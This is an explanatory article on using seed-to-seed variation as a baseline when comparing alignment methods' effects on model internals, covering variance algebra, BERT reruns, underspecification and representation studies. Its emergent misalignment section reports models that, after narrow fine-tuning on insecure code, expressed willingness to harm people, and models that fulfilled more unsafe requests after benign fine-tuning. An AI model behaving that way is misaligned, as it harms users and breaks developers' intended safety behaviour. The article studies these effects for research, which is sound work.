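# Using seed-to-seed variation as the baseline when comparing what alignment methods change inside a model

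## What is being compared, and why one run of each method is not enough

Seed-to-seed variation is the difference between neural networks trained with the same procedure, data and settings but different random choices during training. It matters to researchers who study how alignment training changes the inside of a language model. An alignment method trains a model toward behaviour its developers want, such as following instructions or declining dangerous requests. When two models trained by different methods differ internally, some of that difference would have appeared even if both had been trained by the same method. Researchers need to know how much before they attribute the rest to the methods.

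### The methods

Alignment training starts from a model already trained to predict text from a very large corpus. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, developers typically combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with example answers, raising the probability that the model assigns to those answers. It does not score anything the model writes itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of expert behaviour.

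Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used RLHF to make the InstructGPT models. PPO also trains a value network to predict the score, so that each update depends on whether an answer scored higher or lower than expected.

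Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value network. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper's experiments, and training uses how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average. Jiang and colleagues report that recent work favours methods of this kind over PPO.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each labeled with the better answer. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF, which is high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

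Any of these methods can adjust all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, and training changes only those. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The added matrices had rank 16, meaning that their thin side was 16 numbers wide, and came to 0.37% of the parameters.

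### Recipes, runs and seeds

Two teams can both use DPO but with different preference data, learning rates and amounts of training, so a method's name doesn't fully specify how a model was trained. A recipe is a version of a method with the objective, data, hyperparameters and number of steps all fixed. A run is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one trained model. The base model is the model that all the compared runs start from, and it may already have had some instruction training.

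An experiment therefore always compares one recipe with another, even when its title names methods. The methods' data requirements alone can make this unavoidable. DPO needs pairs of answers, while GRPO needs prompts on which the model can produce several answers and a way to score them, so the two seldom train on exactly the same data.

The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In a LoRA run, it usually sets the starting values of the added matrices. Commonly, one of the two thin matrices starts at random values and the other at zero, so their product is zero. Every run then begins with exactly the base model's behaviour, but the directions in which it can most easily move differ from seed to seed. The seed also sets the order of the training examples. For SFT and DPO, which learn from fixed data, these two effects are most of what the seed does.

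PPO and GRPO have a further source of randomness. As *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) explains, DPO learns from a static dataset, whereas GRPO keeps sampling answers from the current model. A lucky answer early in a GRPO run changes the model, which then generates the next answers. With GRPO, a rerun (another run of the same recipe with a different seed) can therefore learn from different text than the original run.

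### Internals, and how researchers compare them

A comparison of models' internals can look at weights, activations or features. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes when the model reads a text, so they depend on the input as well as the model. Many comparisons use features because there are very many weights and activations, and a single one seldom has a clear meaning.

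A feature in this sense is a direction in activation space that researchers hope corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activations from those entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active entries low. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used dictionaries of 32,768 features with 50 active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

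A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain how to read one in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Each feature has two sets of output weights, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If the two sets are about equally large, both models have the feature, though they may use it differently if the sets point in different directions. If one set is close to zero, the feature belongs to only one model, unless it is an artifact of the crosscoder's training.

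Model diffing is the general name for comparing the internals of two related models to find what training changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a search for differences in features or circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out some computation. Two models may differ because only one has a feature, or because both have it and use it differently.

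One reason to look inside two models that pass the same tests is that they can still behave differently on an input nobody tried. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations catch only what their designers thought to test for.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families with six alignment methods each and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks graded by another language model. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, five of the six methods scored between 7.28 and 7.39, compared with 7.35 for the starting model. The sixth, ORPO, scored 5.41. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the model's activations, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They report that GRPO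 made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate, whereas DPO made them harder to separate on Qwen3 and Llama-3.2. Yet those two methods had nearly the same MT-Bench scores on the Qwen model, 7.35 and 7.39.

Even if DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective, the models they produce may differ internally, because the objective concerns only outputs. The result of Rafailov and colleagues identifies the best probability for each answer, but many different settings of the weights can produce nearly the same probabilities. Measurement is therefore needed to find out whether the methods also agree internally.

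### How seeds inflate the distance between methods

Chen and colleagues write that studies in this literature usually compare one base model with one post-trained run. This design relies on a second run ending up close to the first. That didn't happen in their own SFT experiment, where the distance between two reruns was more than half the distance from either rerun to the base model.

An internal measurement can turn a model into a list of numbers, such as the average activation of each feature over a fixed set of texts. Each run is then a point in space. The average position of method A's runs over all possible seeds is mA. Each run sits at mA plus a deviation due to its seed. These deviations average to zero, and their average squared length is σA². For method B, mB and σB² are defined in the same way.

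The difference between a run of A and a run of B has two parts, the gap between the averages and the difference between the two deviations. Squaring it gives the squared gap, the two squared deviations, and some cross terms. If the runs have independent seeds, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared distance between a run of A and a run of B is

|mA − mB|² + σA² + σB²

For two runs of A the averages cancel, and what remains is 2σA². For two runs of B it is 2σB².

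So a run of A and a run of B will lie some distance apart even when the methods are identical on average. The table gives four cases. Each distance in it is the square root of an expected squared distance, and the distance between any single pair of runs will vary around that value.

| True gap between methods | σA | σB | A run to B run | A run to A run | B run to B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
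| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

In the first row, the squared distance between methods is 16 + 9 + 9 = 34, which gives a distance of 5.8, and the squared distance within each method is 18, which gives 4.2. In the second row, the methods are the same on average, and all three distances are 4.2. A researcher with one run of each method would expect to see about 4.2 in the third row too, although the methods there are 4 apart on average. Measuring that one pair of runs more carefully would not tell the two cases apart, because the missing information is the distance between runs of the same method.

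The last row shows why both methods need reruns. Method B varies much more from seed to seed than method A. Someone who had rerun only A would compare 5.1 with 1.4 and report a large difference between the methods, even though their averages are the same.

By the same algebra, we can estimate |mA − mB|² by taking the mean squared distance between runs of A and runs of B, then subtracting half the mean squared distance within A and half the mean squared distance within B. In the first row that is 34 − 9 − 9 = 16, a gap of 4. The subtraction has to use squares, because subtracting the unsquared distances would give 5.8 − 4.2 = 1.6. Rizzo and Székely (2010) prove the identity for general distributions in *DISCO analysis*, a paper on statistical tests that use distances. They also note that counting each point's zero distance to itself makes the average too small, so the within-method mean should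 include only pairs of different runs.

Suppose the measurement is a single number, and two runs of A give 0 and 4 while two runs of B give 5 and 9. The four squared distances between methods are 25, 81, 1 and 25, with a mean of 33. The squared distance within each method is 16, and half of that is 8. The estimated squared gap is 33 − 8 − 8 = 17, so the estimated gap is about 4.1. Comparing the two averages, 2 and 7, would give a gap of 5. That method overestimates the gap on average because a mean of two runs still includes some of their seed deviations.

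Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity from noisy recordings. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that noise makes the measured distance between two patterns positive even when the true patterns are identical. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that unequal noise distorts some distances more than others, which is the problem in the last row of the table. Their standard correction is to estimate the difference between two patterns twice, from independent data, and multiply the two estimates. With two runs of each method, doing this for both ways of pairing the runs gives exactly the same number as the subtraction. Because the corrected estimate is unbiased, it will sometimes be negative when the true gap is small.

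Many studies measure how far each method moved the model from its base and compare the two displacements, rather than comparing A with B directly. Seed variation affects these displacements too. Because the base is fixed, the expected squared displacement of a run of A is the squared distance from the base to mA, plus σA². Suppose the mean of each method's runs is at distance 4 from the base, with σ = 1 for one method and σ = 5 for the other. Their root-mean-square displacements are 4.1 and 6.4, so the more variable method appears to have changed the model more.

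Two runs that differ inside really are different models, so the seed deviations are not measurement error in the ordinary sense. A diff of one DPO model against one GRPO model may describe that pair correctly, which may be enough for a developer choosing which of the two to release. But it is a mistake to read the diff as a fact about DPO and GRPO, since the next run of either method might not show it. Barez and colleagues make the same argument about sparse autoencoders. When two designs differ by less than reruns of one design do, researchers cannot confidently attribute the difference to the design, and few published comparisons have rigorously checked for this.

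The corrected squared distance also misses some differences between methods. Rizzo and Székely prove that it is zero exactly when the two averages are equal, whatever else differs. It would be zero in the last row of the table, although one method's runs scatter five times as widely as the other's, which plainly matters to anyone using it. They show that the same calculation with unsquared distances, or with distances raised to any power between zero and two, gives zero only when the two distributions of runs are identical.

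## How differently runs of one method behave on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments since 2019 show that changing the seed can change a model's answers, so researchers can't assume that the seed deviations inside models are harmless. Runs of one recipe usually score about the same on questions that resemble their training data, but they can behave very differently on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike that data.

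### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All runs began with the same pretrained weights. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

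On new examples from the same source as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The unfamiliar inputs came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs for detecting reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The mean was 19%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the standard deviation was 17 points.

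The spread was much smaller in other parts of HANS. Every run averaged at least 93% on examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, and scored 4% or less on those where the first sentence was passive and the second reversed its meaning. McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models, and later researchers used them to compare the runs' internals.

### Underspecification

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit the training data equally well. A model that relies on word overlap and a model that uses grammar give the same answer for most ordinary sentence pairs, so the training data do little to favour one over the other. Small random differences, such as the order of the training examples, can determine which solution a run reaches.

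In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models differing only in seed can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on individual predictions.

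Underspecification explains why a standard test can miss differences between runs, because the test comes from the same distribution as the training data, which didn't determine which solution each run would learn. It doesn't imply that runs will differ on every unfamiliar input. The passive sentences were unfamiliar too, but all 100 runs got them wrong, presumably because the pretrained weights and the training data led every run to learn the same shortcut. HANS sentences were also chosen to distinguish reliance on shortcuts from use of grammar, so runs probably vary more on its most variable category than on a typical unfamiliar input.

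McCoy and colleagues did not examine the solutions themselves, so their account of the cause is a conjecture. As remedies, they propose models with stronger built-in preferences and training data that covers more kinds of sentences.

### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which other researchers had removed safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and tested it after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled,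 as judged by a second language model.

In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The training seed may not explain all of this difference. Fraser and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next word, and at temperature 0.7, where it chooses partly at random. They give this case as an example of randomness from training and from word choice adding together at 0.7. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a 2026 study by Larsen in which random word choice alone changed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

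Fine-tuning made every combination of model and dataset substantially more harmful than its base model, and this main finding held for every seed. Raising the temperature had a smaller effect. It made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. The training data contain no such questions, so they are out of distribution.

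In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code for comparison, then repeated both runs with a second seed. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The gap is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive gap means that insecure code made the model less aligned.

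Only two of the 12 models had a statistically significant positive gap with both seeds. Three had a significant positive gap with just one seed, six had none, and one lacked a second seed. The table gives the gaps for six models, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two trained models had the same average score.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
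|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (<0.001) | +4.42 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (<0.001) | +1.21 (<0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (<0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | None |

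A model can be labeled "inconsistent" even if its two seeds differ only by chance. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so gaps of 1.34 and 2.29 could easily come from two equally misaligned runs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is classified as showing no emergent misalignment, provides better evidence of a seed effect. Its two gaps have opposite signs and differ by nearly three standard errors, but it is one of eleven models with two seeds, so even this may be chance. Two seeds per model are enough to show that a verdict from one run may not hold for another, but they give only a rough idea of the spread.

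The same study has a clearer example of a result that changes with the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model repeatedly during training to see whether stopping early would preserve its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In two cases it could not, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost truthfulness when it had learned about 6% of the coding task, and Llama-3.1-70B lost it before learning any of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein describe this as the way these models learn, but the pattern was specific to particular runs. With the other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole task before losing truthfulness, and Llama-3.1-70B learned 93% of it.

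Some evaluations are too noisy to show whether runs differ. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three runs trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time after 180 steps. The interval for the first run is 0.25% to 11.75%, which includes the other two rates.

Some evidence also suggests that broad misalignment can be quite predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example. They varied the schedule and not the seed, so this is only indirect evidence about reruns. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found misalignment in all 12 of their models after training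 on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the test questions than code is. Underspecification would predict this, because training data that bear directly on the test questions leave less room for the answers to vary by chance.

### Seed differences beside method differences

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared alignment methods within one software framework, using the same model family, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The main test was GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school math problems. The models trained on other problems from the same collection, so the test problems were of a familiar kind. The table gives accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

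| Method | Three runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 57.5, 57.9, 58.6 | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| SFT | 53.9, 54.0, 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.7 |
| KTO | 48.9, 51.3, 53.2 | 51.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 48.2, 49.4, 49.6 | 49.1 | 0.7 |

Li reports smaller spreads than the table for SFT (0.6), KTO (1.8) and DPO (0.6). Those figures come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. The table's figures use one less than the number of runs, which is the usual way to estimate a spread from a sample. Li's figure for SGRPO matches that calculation too.

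The 5.3-point gap between SFT and DPO is about seven times either method's standard deviation, and the gap between SGRPO and SFT is also much larger than the spread between runs. The 2.1-point gap between KTO and DPO is not, because KTO's worst run scored below two of the three DPO runs. The difference between SFT and KTO is borderline. Every SFT run beat every KTO run, but with three runs each, if the two methods were identical, all the runs of one would still beat all the runs of the other one time in ten.

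Three runs can also give a misleading spread. In an experiment with five seeds for each of 20 DPO variants, Li found a standard deviation of 2.3 points for ordinary DPO, three times the value in the table. SFT's lead over DPO remains significant in a t-test that uses those five DPO runs (p ≈ 0.01), and KTO was again indistinguishable from DPO. Even these spreads may leave out some seed-to-seed variation, since 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses for all five seeds.

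A software fault caused the identical losses. Li's framework did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so that component used a default seed of 0. The supervised runs (every method except the reinforcement learning ones) started from the same weights and had no other source of randomness, so runs of the same method with different seeds were exact copies. All three DPO runs scored 51.18%. After Li fixed the fault, the three DPO reruns scored 1.6 to 3.0 points lower.

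Li made these corrected reruns only for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The paper's most striking claim is that SimPO, a DPO variant that was the worst supervised method at 1.5 billion, came first at 7 billion with 85.8%. DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. The reported spread is zero for all three, so there is in effect one run per method. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is more than twice the largest difference between seeds in the corrected reruns (4.3 points). Its lead of about 2 points over DPO is smaller than the 4-point difference between two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters.

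On tests further from the training data, the methods hardly differed. Five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Six methods had average scores within 0.47 points of each other on three general reasoning tests, and none of those averages was more than 0.3 points from the starting model's. Training barely changed the abilities these general tests measure, so neither the method nor the seed could make much difference to them.

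### What error bars over test questions leave out

Most published error bars estimate how much a model's score would change if it had answered a different set of similar questions. If the model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75% on 1,000 questions, that is 1.4 percentage points. This calculation treats the trained model as fixed, so it doesn't estimate how much the score would change if the model were retrained with a different seed.

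Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, at first with one run of each recipe. After spending several weeks on new training data, they trained one recipe with three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of every data or recipe change they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

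The paper puts the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describes variation between training runs as roughly twice as large. The standard deviation over the three seeds was 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the comparable figure for seeds is 1.96 × 4.4, or ±8.6, which is two and a half times as large. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. But even 2.3 would give a margin of ±4.5, which is still larger than the error from the choice of questions.

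The low-scoring run scored 35.6 on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two, and failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. An error bar calculated from either of the better runs could not have shown that a run might do this badly. Other behaviour hardly varied. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. How much runs of one method differ therefore depends on what is measured as well as on the method.

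Limited computing is one reason that researchers report only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of evaluation questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, covers 104 combinations of models and training conditions. Its uncertainty estimates reflect variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs, because more seeds would have required substantially more computing.

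Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show how a comparison based on one seed can mislead. They fine-tuned a model to pick the true description of an image from three candidates. With their original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval over test questions of 0.1 to 2.0. They then retrained at both sizes with three new seeds, and the average error rates were 3.97% and 4.03%. The original interval barely excluded zero, and the comparison was one of several, so luck with the test questions might also explain the original result.

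### How much of the spread comes from the test itself

Score differences between reruns can also exaggerate how much the runs differ. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are borderline, and each run has an even chance of getting each of them right, independently of the rest. The number of correct answers will then vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or about 7, which is 0.7 percentage points. Two runs will typically score about a point apart through luck alone, and the higher-scoring run would have no advantage on new questions.

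Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that in standard image classification, most of the variation in accuracy between runs does not carry over to new test images. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

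Jordan also derived a formula for separating the two kinds of variation. Let V be the variance of the test score over runs. For question i, let v_i be the variance over runs of a value that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a fraction p_i of the runs get the question right, v_i is p_i(1 − p_i). The estimated variance in accuracy on the whole population of similar questions is

n/(n − 1) × (V − (v_1 + … + v_n)/n²)

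The subtracted term is the variance the score would have if each run's errors were independent across questions. The remaining variance comes from runs getting many questions right or wrong together. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation was 0.15 points for the test score but only 0.03 points for true accuracy.

An error bar over test questions treats each answer as a separate draw, so it already accounts for independent errors. It leaves out variation in true accuracy between runs, which can be large when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a small dataset of paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large, almost as large as the 2.24-point standard deviation of BERT-large's test scores.

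Jordan's other exception is distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan did not find out why. The contrast is much larger in McCoy and colleagues' runs of BERT-base. Jordan found this model size stable on a familiar test, but McCoy and colleagues' runs had a standard deviation of 17 points on swapped sentences. If errors on different sentences were independent and mean accuracy were 19%, a spread that large would occur only on a test of about five sentences.

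Calculating exactly how much scores would vary from independent errors requires every run's answer to every question. Total scores alone still give an upper limit, because for a given average score, independent errors make scores vary most when all questions are equally hard. That limit is √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for the ordinary error bar, which gives 1.4 points for models that get about half of GSM8K right. Independent errors could therefore explain the entire 0.7-point spread among Li's SFT runs, but probably not all of the 2.3-point spread among the five DPO runs.

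For the harmfulness scores of Fraser and colleagues, the limit is about 2 points. At that limit, five runs would span 4.6 points on average. The range of 9 points is about twice that, but it was the largest in a study that covered four combinations of model and data, five stages of training and two temperatures. The runs certainly differed on particular requests, but it is less certain that they differed in overall harmfulness. Settling that would require the answers to individual requests.

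## How differently runs of one method turn out inside

Test scores don't show whether two runs reach their answers in the same way. The same training method can produce more than one kind of internal solution, and the kind a model learns can determine how it answers unfamiliar inputs. Other internal properties hardly depend on the seed.

### Two groups among the BERT runs

The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues agreed on ordinary sentence pairs but varied widely on pairs with swapped words. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of this variation in the weights. They took two runs with weights θA and θB and built models on the straight line between them:

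θ(α) = αθA + (1 − α)θB, with α between 0 and 1

Averaging two runs weight by weight, in varying proportions and with no further training, gives a line of models between them. The runs are linearly connected if the loss on ordinary examples doesn't rise along this line. A rise is called a barrier. For example, if two runs each have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.2 high.

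The five runs that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS were linearly connected to one another, and so were the five that did worst, but barriers separated the two groups. Juneja and colleagues then grouped the runs automatically by the highest barrier on any part of the line between them, which they call the convexity gap. They calculated this gap using only ordinary examples, yet a run's group predicted its accuracy on HANS.

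A barrier can appear even between two networks that do the same computation, if their neurons are in a different order, because averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons and raises the loss. Juneja and colleagues checked for this with an algorithm that matches up the neurons of two networks. The algorithm found that no reordering was needed, so the two groups probably do contain different solutions.

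More training would not have merged the groups. In a second experiment, on recognising duplicate questions, as training continued, runs near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but runs deep inside either group moved further in.

The group that did better on swapped words was also using a shortcut. Its runs tended to classify a sentence as implying any complete phrase inside it, although "If it rained, the match ended" does not imply "It rained". The other group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words and did better on such examples. Testing on these examples instead would therefore have reversed which runs seemed to generalize well.

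Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used model stitching to locate the difference within the network. They ran text through the first layers of one BERT run and passed the activations directly to the remaining layers of another. They took the ten runs that did best on the word-overlap examples and the ten that did worst, stitched all 190 pairs among them, and tested the stitched models on ordinary sentence pairs.

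Stitching at early layers barely reduced accuracy. When more than 75% of the layers came from the first run, accuracy dropped significantly if the two runs belonged to different groups, but hardly at all if they belonged to the same group. So the runs seem to build similar features in their early layers and diverge in their later ones. Brown and colleagues used only the best and worst runs, which left out the intermediate cases. Juneja and colleagues found that runs near the boundary between groups behave a little like the other group, so the division is less sharp than the stitching results suggest.

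Groups like these complicate the use of reruns as a baseline. Suppose a quarter of a recipe's runs fall into the smaller group. Two reruns will land in different groups with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%. A researcher who compares only one pair of seeds will therefore usually see just the short distance within a group, and may mistake the longer distance between groups for an effect of the method. The runs' average position in weight space can also mislead, because it may lie on the barrier, where the loss is high and no run ends up.

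### The pretraining lottery

The BERT runs all started from the same pretrained weights. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) varied the pretraining seed instead. They trained 278 small six-layer transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order.

The training text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a position on a map. It gave only relations between cities, such as the distance between two of them, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities.

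In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The OOD test mixed the two regions, so a model needed a single map covering both. An answer was correct if it was within 10 degrees, and a model's score was the highest accuracy it reached during fine-tuning. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Models whose pretraining text never related the two regions scored up to 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

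All 278 models had final pretraining losses within 5% of each other, but their OOD scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 passed the threshold, and 15 scored 0.30 or more. The median model scored 0.89 on new in-distribution examples, and many models that did well there failed the OOD test.

The remaining differences in loss don't explain the result. Models with lower loss did somewhat better on average (r = −0.41), but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the best 15. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss, the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

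### The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed

To compare the two sources of variation, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. The table gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, with each model labeled by its score in the main experiment.

| Pretrained model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good (0.40 or more) | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
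| Good (0.30 to 0.40) | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline (0.205 to 0.30) | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor (0.205 or less) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in these scores. That figure is inflated because Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover the whole range. When they repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model.

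How much the fine-tuning seed matters depends on the base model. Poor models failed with every seed, good ones succeeded with every seed, and each borderline model passed the threshold with some seeds and failed with others. The seed-to-seed variation measured on one base model may therefore be much too small or too large to use as a baseline for another.

Yang and Park also tested whether the initial weights or the data order made a model good. They paired each of ten models' initial weights with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained all 90 combinations. A model's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). A good model apparently needs a favourable combination of the two.

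### Copying a representation from one run to another

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their representations of the cities, meaning the activations that encode each city. They changed the representations and measured the effect on the scores, because a correlation between the two could have come from some other result of the seed that affected both.

In one experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average out-of-distribution score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The coordinates also gave the model a consistent label for each city, which might have helped by itself. To test this, they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, which kept the labels consistent but made the map wrong. With the wrong coordinates, the score stayed at 0.17.

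Another experiment copied the representation of a very good model, the teacher, into two poor ones. Yang and Park continued the poor model's pretraining on ordinary text with a loss that pulled its fifth-layer activations toward the teacher's:

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the model's fifth-layer activation on the text x. They kept using this loss during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor model to match the teacher's next-character probabilities, using the same text and number of steps.

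| Treatment | OOD score, first poor model | OOD score, second poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying the outputs, at five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

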